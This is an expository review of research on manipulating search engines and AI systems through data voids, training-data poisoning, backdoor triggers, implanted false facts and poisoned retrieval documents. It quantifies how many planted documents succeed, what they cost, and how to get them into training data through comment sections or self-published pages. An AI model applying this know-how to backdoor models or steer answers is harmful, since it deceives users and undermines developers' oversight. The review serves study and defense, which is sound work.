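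Outdated terms are vulnerable partly because search engines tend to favor recent pages, and few people still write pages that use those terms. Suppose people still look up a disease by a name that doctors abandoned twenty years ago. Someone selling a cure could write a new page under the old name, and the page would have the advantage of being recent. Such voids fill gradually, and there may be no news event to draw attention to them.

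With fragmented concepts, as in the two Vatican searches, good pages exist but use other words. A manipulator who can get people to use one side's vocabulary doesn't have to outrank the other side's pages.

Problematic queries are phrases that respectable writers avoid. Dylann Roof, the South Carolina church killer, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. According to *Data voids*, nobody outside white supremacist circles made websites using those words. News coverage of the murders then brought other pages into the results and filled the void, which took a great deal of honest work. White nationalists opened a new void just by switching to another phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

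Golebiewski and boyd consider problematic queries and outdated terms much easier for search engines to handle than new terms or breaking news. That makes sense, since a company can look for an old phrase in advance but can't prepare for one that nobody has used yet. However, their evidence includes only successes, not the planted pages that nobody found, so it can't show how often the method works or what it costs on average.

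### Sending people to the prepared query

Manipulators who use priming often publish their pages first and promote the phrase afterwards, so that the results are ready when people start searching. For Harrold-Oklaunion, *Data voids* suggests that they could promote the name on talk radio or by editing Wikipedia to claim that somebody came from there.

Search suggestions can then promote a manipulator's phrase further. They come from earlier searches, so a phrase that enough people type may appear to others who never meant to look for it. "Antifa" became a suggestion for Sutherland Springs this way. The manipulator also needs to fill only the first page of results, since people went on to the second page in fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

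In boyd's account, these manipulators wanted to surround a term with related material that drew people further in, rather than bring everyone to a single website. A careful reader who compared several pages would then find that they agreed, without knowing that the same small group had written them.

Checking a claim by searching can therefore backfire. In five experiments, Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge whether news articles were true, and compared their answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers (*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, *Nature*, 2023). Searching online made people more likely to believe the false articles, by 19% in one experiment that encouraged a randomly chosen group to search.

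In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded people's search results. The increase in belief was concentrated among those who had received low-quality results. The researchers didn't assign those results at random, and people who write poor queries may also be easier to persuade, so this finding is weaker evidence than the finding that searching itself increased belief. But one would expect this pattern if a false story had few accurate pages to contradict it.

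### What carries over to AI answers

Search engines never solved the problem of spam. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized, carry more affiliate links and show signs of poorer writing. Search-engine updates reduced the spam only temporarily. Product reviews are among the most crowded subjects on the web, so this is good evidence that plenty of manipulation also happens on well-documented topics. But a heavily optimized review isn't necessarily false, and the study didn't measure how much publishers spent.

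Much of this applies to AI search because it starts by retrieving pages. Googlebombs should carry over poorly because they changed only the ranking, and a model that read Bush's biography would find nothing there about a miserable failure. A content-farm article should carry over well, since it answers one narrow question in plain words that a model can easily reuse. But content farms originally relied on visits for advertising income, so they gain little when a chatbot repeats an article to someone who never opens it, whereas a promoter of Ulvexa gains as soon as the parent believes the answer.

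People rarely look past the first page of search results, but ChatGPT can gather dozens of candidate pages for one question. Those could include a planted page that few people would have scrolled down to.

The largest difference is that readers of an AI answer don't see the list of search results, which could hint that information was scarce if it looked odd. Those hints mattered because search engines in the 2010s showed no explicit warning of this, although Google has since added warnings to some searches. In Aslett's experiments, however, searching made people more likely to believe false articles even though they could see the list, so losing it may remove less protection than expected.

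## Training experiments on how many documents change a model

Search spam is a useful guide to AI search, but a planted page can also change what a model learns in training. Researchers can study this effect more directly by training two models on different, known numbers of planted documents and comparing them.

### Success with 250 documents

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which an arbitrary trigger phrase came just before gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, so that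 the model would write normally until a prompt contained the phrase and then produce gibberish.

The poisoning worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and at no size with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They considered an increase of 50 enough for noticeable damage, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every size. They ran each combination of settings three times, for 72 models in all, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

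The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, about 22 times as large a share. If success depended on the share of training tokens, the largest model would have needed roughly 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden some of the diluting effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and success still depended on how many planted documents the model had seen. They found the same pattern in a model that learned to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. The pattern also held in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset), where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. Anthropic, which collaborated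 on the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors.

Ordinary text would rarely contain the trigger, so the models can't have learned much from the clean documents about what normally follows it. Like the promoter's pages about Ulvexa, the planted documents in effect had no competition, and billions of words on other subjects didn't dilute their influence. This suggests that the size of a training set does nothing to protect a sparsely documented topic.

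That step is an inference, because Souly and colleagues planted a behavior, not a fact, and didn't measure how many planted documents it takes to outweigh honest ones on the same subject. A false claim about aspirin might need far more than 250 documents, while a claim about Ulvexa might need far fewer if Feldman's argument about examples that appear only once applies to language models.

### A more complicated behavior

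Gibberish is probably one of the easier things to teach a model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to teach an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, to issue one particular harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put them through clean post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Souly and colleagues hadn't tested whether their backdoors would survive those stages.

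Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if even one of 32 responses contained the command. With 250 planted documents, the command never appeared at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, it appeared for at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the middle model's unusually high 20.8%. In the main experiment, which used roughly ten times as many planted documents, three runs of the same model had success rates between 0.3% and 9.4%. The single-run results are too weak to show that 50,000 documents are enough at one model size and too few at another.

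The planted documents were also much shorter than in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, but length doesn't explain the whole difference. A set of 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and still had almost no effect. The number of documents needed depends on what the outsider wants the model to do.

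In the main experiment, planted documents made up 0.1% of the training text. The largest model issued the command for 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string, and for 92.7% when the trigger was a kind of text that also appears in everyday requests. This is some evidence against the idea that a trigger works best when nobody else uses it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because a command of that type would also seem more natural in the everyday requests.

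### What models know about rare subjects

An outsider who wants to plant a false fact also has to overcome what the model already knows, and models generally know less about obscure subjects. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions more accurately when the training data contained more relevant documents. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset for testing how models reason about obscure entities, describes this relationship as causal as well as correlational. The causal evidence matters because questions about famous subjects might be easier. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) notes that Kandpal's group retrained models to make the comparison. It also describes a 2023 study by Alex Mallen and colleagues, which found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the popularity of the person or thing in the question.

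Newer models still have this gap. *AFCS* (2026), which presents a way to generate training documents from individual facts, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and the model got only 23% right. The researchers then trained it further on documents generated from Wikipedia. For the two least-viewed groups of subjects, accuracy was nearly six percentage points higher with their method than with one that rewrites existing text, and more than seven points higher in a 32-billion-parameter model. For subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, the two methods did about equally well.

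Well-made documents therefore seem to change a model's answers most on topics with little training data. These documents were accurate, but training doesn't distinguish accurate documents from false ones, so false documents should also have the most effect on these topics. There was already some evidence that narrow targets are vulnerable. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a classifier fail on one small group of inputs while it continued to work on most others. However, they studied classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories.

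### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims rather than triggers. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on documents describing a world in which a claim was true, then tested whether the model would use the claim, defend it and apply it to related problems. The 24 claims varied in plausibility, from a report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

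The false claims typically began to take hold at 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, with the least plausible claims needing the most documents. The probability the model assigned to a claim before fine-tuning accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. This is roughly what the Bayesian calculation predicts.

Some claims concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. To test how deeply the model had absorbed the implanted claims, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true claims from implanted false ones using the model's internal activity. The probes detected most of the false claims, but none about events after the cutoff. They also missed three of five claims about recent events that the training data did contradict. Claims that conflicted with basic science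 were much less stable. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

A recent event that no document describes is a good stand-in for a sparse topic, so this experiment is some of the better evidence that models hold falsehoods most firmly when nothing contradicts them. But Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that the events had not happened. The false versions were already more plausible than the truth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing documents from the effect of plausibility.

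Once a model had learned a claim, it usually kept it. Neither instructions to reason from first principles nor longer reasoning made much difference. One model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F mentioned the usual advice of 350°F in its reasoning and then rejected it. The apparent standing of the people and institutions in the documents also hardly mattered. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing them, left the results about the same. An outsider trying to influence a model through its training data may therefore gain little by imitating a trusted source, whereas a trusted site could help a good deal in AI search.

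The documents are cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues estimate that the 40,000 used for each claim in their main runs cost about $80 with one commercial model and would cost $16 with another. For an outsider, nearly all the expense would come from getting the documents into the training data.

Training a model on many false statements about a fact can change its answers even when the fact is very well known. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave eight models further training on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. With 500 statements, the two smallest models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases.

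However, the models didn't consistently act on the false facts. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which the model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. The models still had some of the correct knowledge, which the game revealed and a direct question did not. It may thus be fairly easy to change a model's stated answer about a famous fact but harder to change everything that depends on it.

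The opposite happened with a real rumor. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offenses and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the text in that round of training. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model then asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. It often did so without giving the false number, so a check that looked only for "183" would have missed many of these answers.

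All these experiments added the false documents in a concentrated round of training after the model had learned from ordinary text. Planted web pages would normally be scattered through a far larger collection, with honest text before and after them. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened their German-language backdoor, so the order probably matters. The figures of 1,000 statements and 2,000 to 10,000 documents are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of fact than for estimating how many planted pages it would take to change a model through the open web.

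### Planted documents against honest ones

To test the claim about sparse topics directly, researchers would plant a fixed number of false documents and vary the number of accurate ones about the same fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts and varied the share of texts that gave a false answer.

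| False share of the texts | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

Typically, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the share of false answers roughly followed the share of false texts. Honest documents about a fact therefore seem to protect it, unlike the clean text on other subjects in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so raising the share of false texts also raised their number and reduced the number of honest ones. The results can't show whether an outsider facing ten times as many honest documents would need ten times as many planted ones.

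One of their findings goes against the claim that sparse coverage makes facts easier to overwrite. The models' preferences shifted most on concrete, common facts, while specialized or time-specific ones stayed comparatively stable. It may matter that none of the 52 facts was truly obscure, since even the more technical ones, such as the atomic number of gold, are the kind found in many textbooks. The false answers to common questions may also have been easier to learn for reasons unrelated to coverage, since "tiger" is a more natural substitute for "cheetah" than one date is for another. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that less training data on a topic always makes a model easier to mislead about it.

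Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor the truth when true and false documents are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one made by an error generator. He compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions the generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

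When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Roughly half of that shortfall disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. With one false rule of a different kind, the models gave the correct solution slightly more often than the false one. Overall, the models filtered out some random errors but hardly any consistent ones. People who make honest mistakes about an obscure fact tend to make different ones, whereas a promoter's pages all agree. If larger models behave similarly on ordinary facts, one honest document would cancel about one planted document, as the simple majority count assumes.

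However, some documents may influence a model more than others. *Formality is Favored* (2024) describes training models on conflicting biographies of invented people. Krestnikov summarizes the result as a preference for formal, well-presented text. Such a preference would favor a careful promoter over a hobbyist who has the facts right but writes badly.

Daniel Alber and colleagues tested a heavily documented subject, medicine. They reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, though the models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. A large, accurate literature evidently doesn't protect a field from a small number of false documents. But the result doesn't show that an obscure disease would need as many false documents as a common one.

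### Getting documents into the training data

The planted documents in these experiments were certain to reach the model, but most documents planted on the web would not. Anthropic points out that attackers were already limited more by their access to the training data than by the number of documents they could write.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of getting text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters used for Olmo 3's training data. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen page adds text to the training set.

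At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 attempts would result in a posted comment, because most of the pages would have no comment section.

The real number could be much higher. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If only those pages were usable, the total would rise to more than 800,000. Moderators would also delete some comments, which the simulation didn't cover because the researchers avoided posting on live sites. The figure of 250 comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, whereas the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so it is doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect.

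An outsider who publishes their own pages has a better chance of getting text into the training data. The filters for Olmo 3 kept about 15% of crawled documents before deduplication. If planted pages passed at the same rate, about 1,600 crawled pages would leave 250 in the data. This estimate is crude because crawlers may never visit new sites, and near-identical pages would count as duplicates. Still, 1,600 pages is a modest amount of writing to target a question that has no honest sources.

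Filtering also removes some kinds of planted text more reliably than others. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish of the sort used in the best-known attack, by Souly and colleagues, survived in 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Ordinary false sentences would therefore often get through.

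Graf and colleagues then tested whether such claims changed a model's preferences between Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna, and Citroën and Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, initially favored the chosen company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. When planted claims made up 0.001% of its training tokens, or about 520,000 tokens, the figure rose to 63.7%. A great many web pages discuss these companies, but there is no consensus on the web about which is better. Such a preference may be easy to shift for the same reason as a fact about an obscure subject, because the model doesn't already strongly favor one answer.

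Post-training removed most of the effect. The same model then favored the chosen company 53.6% of the time, 2.3 points more than a clean model. With a hundred times as much planted text, the difference was still only 2.6 points. With that much text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found instead that backdoors survived post-training better in larger models. The two groups planted different things, a mild preference and an exact command, and neither tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one. It is therefore uncertain whether a false fact about a sparse topic would fade like the preference or persist like the command. It might persist because the examples used in post-training are unlikely to mention the topic.

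## Laboratory experiments on retrieved documents that conflict

A planted page can change a model's answer even if it was never in the training data, as long as the model reads it when someone asks a question. Researchers study this by building their own AI search systems, varying the mix of planted and honest documents the model sees, and observing how the answer changes.

### A few texts among millions

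*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) established the design for these experiments. The researchers took 100 factual questions from each of three standard test collections and chose a wrong answer to each. GPT-4 then wrote five passages of about 30 words supporting each wrong answer. The researchers put the question at the start of every passage so that the retrieval program would rate the passage as highly relevant.

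One collection, Natural Questions, contained 2,681,468 honest texts. With five planted texts per question, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The rates for the other two collections, which had 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, were 99% and 91%. A chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages still gave the chosen wrong answer 95% of the time on the Natural Questions items. As in the training experiments by Souly and colleagues, a large amount of text on other subjects gave almost no protection.

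However, the system read only five texts per question, and on Natural Questions about 96% of them were planted. The model usually had no genuine text to compare them with, even though the collection often contained the right answer. When the planted texts didn't begin with the question, they made up only about half of the five on Natural Questions, and the success rate fell to 69%.

Of 1,000 questions that the planted texts did not target, 0.3% brought up a planted text, and none got a different answer because of it. An outsider therefore has to plant text for each question separately.

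The success rates are slightly too high because Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained the wrong answer as a success. One such response said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". When the researchers checked GPT-4's responses by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

### Adding honest texts

In another test, Zou and colleagues kept the number of retrieved texts at five and varied how many were planted. The table shows how often the system gave the wrong answer the researchers wanted.

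| Planted texts out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first planted text worked about half the time, and on Natural Questions it added nearly as much to the success rate as the other four combined. This means the model wasn't simply adopting the majority claim, because then the first two planted texts would have had no effect.

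One reason may be that many of the honest texts did not answer the question. The system retrieved texts because they resembled the question, and without any planted texts it got only 70% of the Natural Questions items right. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that most questions in its test database had five or fewer relevant honest texts. Where the table lists four honest texts, only one or two may have contradicted the planted claim.

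The same problem limits what a system can gain by reading more. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 texts instead of five, the five planted ones made up only about 10% of what the model read. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, fell from 99% to 41%. The drop was large, but most of the 45 honest texts probably contained little about the question. On a sparsely documented topic, retrieving more pages may not add any honest sources.

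In newer tests, adding planted documents beyond the first made even less difference. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that search repeatedly and then write a long report. They gave 100 research tasks to six combinations of software and model, and counted the reports that endorsed a chosen false conclusion. On average, 0% did so with no planted document, 54.7% with one, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Extra documents had more effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, where the share rose from 27% with one to 54% with three, but changed little beyond that.

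These agents could also search the web, so honest pages were available. Zhu and colleagues kept only planted documents that five models with search access had all identified as misleading, and three of those five models also ran the agents. The models could spot a false document when asked to check it, but often didn't check while writing a report. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the document arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its conclusions, presumably because the agent had no time left to find anything better.

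*The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated internet. A single plausible false article at the top of the search results made the accuracy of six leading models collapse. The models had unrestricted access to truthful pages but did little extra searching.

Both results are a problem for the simplest version of the claim about sparse topics, since one document was often enough to steer the answer even though honest pages existed. But some of the false conclusions in the deep-research tests were about a method or event that didn't exist. Honest pages were no more likely to deny these than to deny the red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow, so some of the tasks may have contained a small data void.

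For common misconceptions, the effect was smaller. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o three passages for each of 74 questions it could answer correctly without documents, and told it to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer on 28 questions when none of the passages was false, 31 when one was, 34 when two were and 42 when all three were. False passages thus added at most 14 errors. Giving GPT-4o any passages at all caused more, perhaps because the supposedly clean ones were automatic search results that could be incomplete or off the point.

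Irrelevant text can also make conflicts harder to resolve. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), a method designed for such conflicts scored only 34.4% on a test that mixed misinformation with ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents.

An outsider can also plant a text that tries to discredit the accurate ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example about the television series *The O.C.*, which had four seasons. The planted text states that many outdated sources wrongly give the number as four and that the latest data confirms six. GPT-4o-mini answered six. This tactic makes a single text more useful on a well-documented topic, where the outsider can predict what the other pages say.

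Other experiments suggest that attackers must plant more pages when more documents compete with them. *ImportSnare* (2025) tested coding assistants by planting pages about Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The attack began to succeed more often when planted pages exceeded 3% of the documents that mentioned Matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole collection. If the same threshold applied to other libraries, an attacker would need about 300 planted pages for a library with 10,000 relevant pages, but only one for a library with 30. The threshold comes from one library, though, and may not apply to others.

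*SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one text for each of 3,452 questions and found that, overall, the texts were retrieved less often and succeeded less often as the collection grew. The texts planted by Zou and colleagues, by contrast, did just as well in the largest collection. Those texts repeated the exact question, which may have made them almost impossible to outrank but also made them look odd. Human reviewers flagged 56.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 14.7% of the smoother texts in *SilentRetrieval*. An outsider who makes a page look natural may therefore face more competition from genuine pages.

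### What the model already knows

A planted document also competes with what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this on six leading models of the time, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. For each question, they altered the answer in a relevant document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and gave the document to the models. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. Consistent with Bayes' rule, they did so more often when they had been less confident in their own answer, and less often when the document's answer was further from the truth.

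Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared familiar and unfamiliar subjects more directly. They asked models to judge 80 false claims that contradicted known facts and 80 about invented people. Without a supporting report, the models accepted at most 7% of the first group and 1% of the second. The table shows the shares they accepted after reading three identical news reports.

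| Model | Claims against known facts | Claims about invented people |
|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 76% |

Both columns had the same number of planted reports and no honest reports contradicting them. The difference must therefore come mainly from what the models had learned in training, which is good evidence that their answers are easier to manipulate on unfamiliar subjects. The comparison doesn't show how much each additional honest page would help.

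Prior knowledge also makes models resist accurate updates. The same models accepted only 11% to 39% of legitimate updates to known facts after three reports, so they resisted corrections about as much as falsehoods. They accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had no way to tell which were true.

### Relevance, credibility and repetition

When a model's own knowledge doesn't settle a conflict between documents, its answer depends on features of the documents themselves. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that took opposite sides on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that matter to human readers, such as scientific references and a neutral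 tone. This favors an outsider, who can write a page to fit one exact question, over an honest expert, who usually writes about the whole subject.

Later experiments found that some marks of credibility do affect which documents models follow. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, each attributed to a different made-up source. Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, documents written like research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion from 54% of documents attributed to prestigious institutions but only 8% of those attributed to obscure ones. However, a language model had generated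 both the papers and the list of institutions, so an outsider can benefit from these preferences by imitating a good source.

Repetition can also outweigh credibility. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media table twice, under two different usernames, every model switched to it from the government table, with an average shift of 34 points. Showing it twice under the same username shifted the preference by 30 points. When the table appeared only once with both usernames above it, the shift was six points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of usernames attached to it.

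A promoter of Ulvexa could thus gain by publishing the same claim several times. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 21% of claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical ones. For a small Llama model, the share rose from 6% to 71%. The apparent number of publishers also mattered, as the Llama model accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so copies could add little.

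More copies didn't always raise acceptance. With ten copies, phi4's acceptance fell to 50% and the Llama model's to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. A language model can reword an article for almost nothing, so a preference for varied reports is only a small obstacle to steering answers.

The way a system divides its documents can also change the result. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words either as one record or as four. Splitting one source into four records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four separate sources into one record reduced theirs by 9 to 32 points. An outsider may be able to exploit this by spreading one article over several pages. A system that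 merges several honest sources into one record can also weaken the evidence against a falsehood.

Some evidence suggests that repetition has little effect. In work by Ross and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu, Zhou and Wang, duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved a model's answers to questions about fictional subjects, while diverse documents improved them a great deal. But those documents were all honest, and the work tested whether the model could find the right answer, not which side it would take in a dispute. Repetition may still influence which of two conflicting claims a model accepts, even if it does little to help the model understand a subject.

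### Competing for space in an answer

Most people who want to influence AI answers are probably trying to sell something, and they only need their own page to get more space in the answer, even if a rival's page is correct. In *GEO* (2024), the paper that introduced the term generative engine optimization, Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine ways of rewriting a page to do this. Some added quotations, statistics or citations. Others made the text simpler, more fluent, more technical or more authoritative in tone, or added unusual words or search keywords.

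The researchers built a system that wrote answers from Google's top five results and measured each page's visibility, mainly by how much of the answer drew on it and how early it appeared. The best methods increased visibility by up to 40%, and adding quotations, statistics or citations was among the most effective. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old trick for search engines, didn't help. Lower-ranked pages gained the most. Adding citations raised the visibility of fifth-ranked pages by 115%, while top-ranked pages lost about 30% on average.

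However, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto et al., 2025) found that most such methods were largely ineffective for both product recommendations and ordinary questions. Moving a page higher in the list of documents given to the model worked much better. The gains from a method also shrank as more competitors adopted it.

Gains should shrink as more pages make changes, because the pages compete for a fixed amount of space. Suppose five pages each supply 20% of an answer. If one improves its visibility by 40%, it supplies 28% and the other four lose eight percentage points in total. If all five make equally effective changes, each still supplies 20% despite the work.

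When only one page covers a topic, it already supplies the whole answer, so optimizing it can't increase its share. The promoter of Ulvexa can skip the quotations and statistics, unless the system would otherwise ignore the page or decline to answer. GEO is therefore mostly needed on crowded topics, and the amount needed tends to rise as rivals respond. It may help most on questions with only a few competitors who haven't optimized their pages.

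### Security agents with little else to read

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested what happens when an AI agent acts on a planted document. Their agents looked for ways to exploit software vulnerabilities, using a collection of 8,651 security write-ups. The researchers wrote false write-ups that typically described the real vulnerability correctly, then either claimed that some protection made it harmless or recommended an attack that wouldn't work. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

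One experiment tested an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 with one false write-up for each of 11 real vulnerabilities. The agent rejected the write-ups for the three well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging program. The other eight vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data ended, and the agent accepted the write-ups for seven of them. The eighth was a flaw in the database program Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted that write-up, but Opus 4.6 rejected it using its knowledge of how Redis works.

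Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. If the program's code is available and contradicts a claim, the agent usually notices. If the code doesn't show whether the claim is true, a model with enough background knowledge may still reject it. But the agents consistently accepted claims that depend on how outside software behaves when it runs. They could in principle have run the software to check, but none tried.

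Even when a new vulnerability has no honest write-ups, an agent can avoid being misled if it can inspect the code. Most questions in AI search can't be checked this way. For example, a chatbot can't test Ulvexa for a parent who asks about it.

The difference between zero out of three and seven out of eight can't be attributed to the number of honest sources alone. For the newer vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues deliberately chose claims that the agent couldn't settle from the description, and in some of their tests they removed correct write-ups to create a shortage. They also classified the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent had accepted the false claim, so the classification doesn't independently predict the result. They report that acceptance fell as competing evidence increased, and that comparing several sources helped only when a correct one existed.

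### The step these tests skip

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers put the planted document directly into the model's input or into a collection that the system was sure to search. On the open web, an outsider must first get a page indexed and ranked highly enough for the system to read it. In their test of Gemini Deep Research, Zhu and colleagues bypassed this step by supplying the false documents as local files while the agent searched the web as usual.

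Zou and colleagues did include a retrieval step, but their texts opened with the user's exact question, which commercial systems often rewrite before searching. But rewriting alone may not help much. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions before searching, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

The ranking method can make a larger difference. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) found that adversarial pages made up 19% of the pages a simple keyword-based ranker returned. Rankers based on language models let fewer through but needed much more computing power. Commercial search engines also consider links and a site's reputation, which the collections in these experiments mostly lack.

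Experiments that skip the ranking step probably make well-documented topics look easier to manipulate than they are, because ranking is where a planted page mostly competes with legitimate pages.

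## Field experiments with planted pages on live AI search

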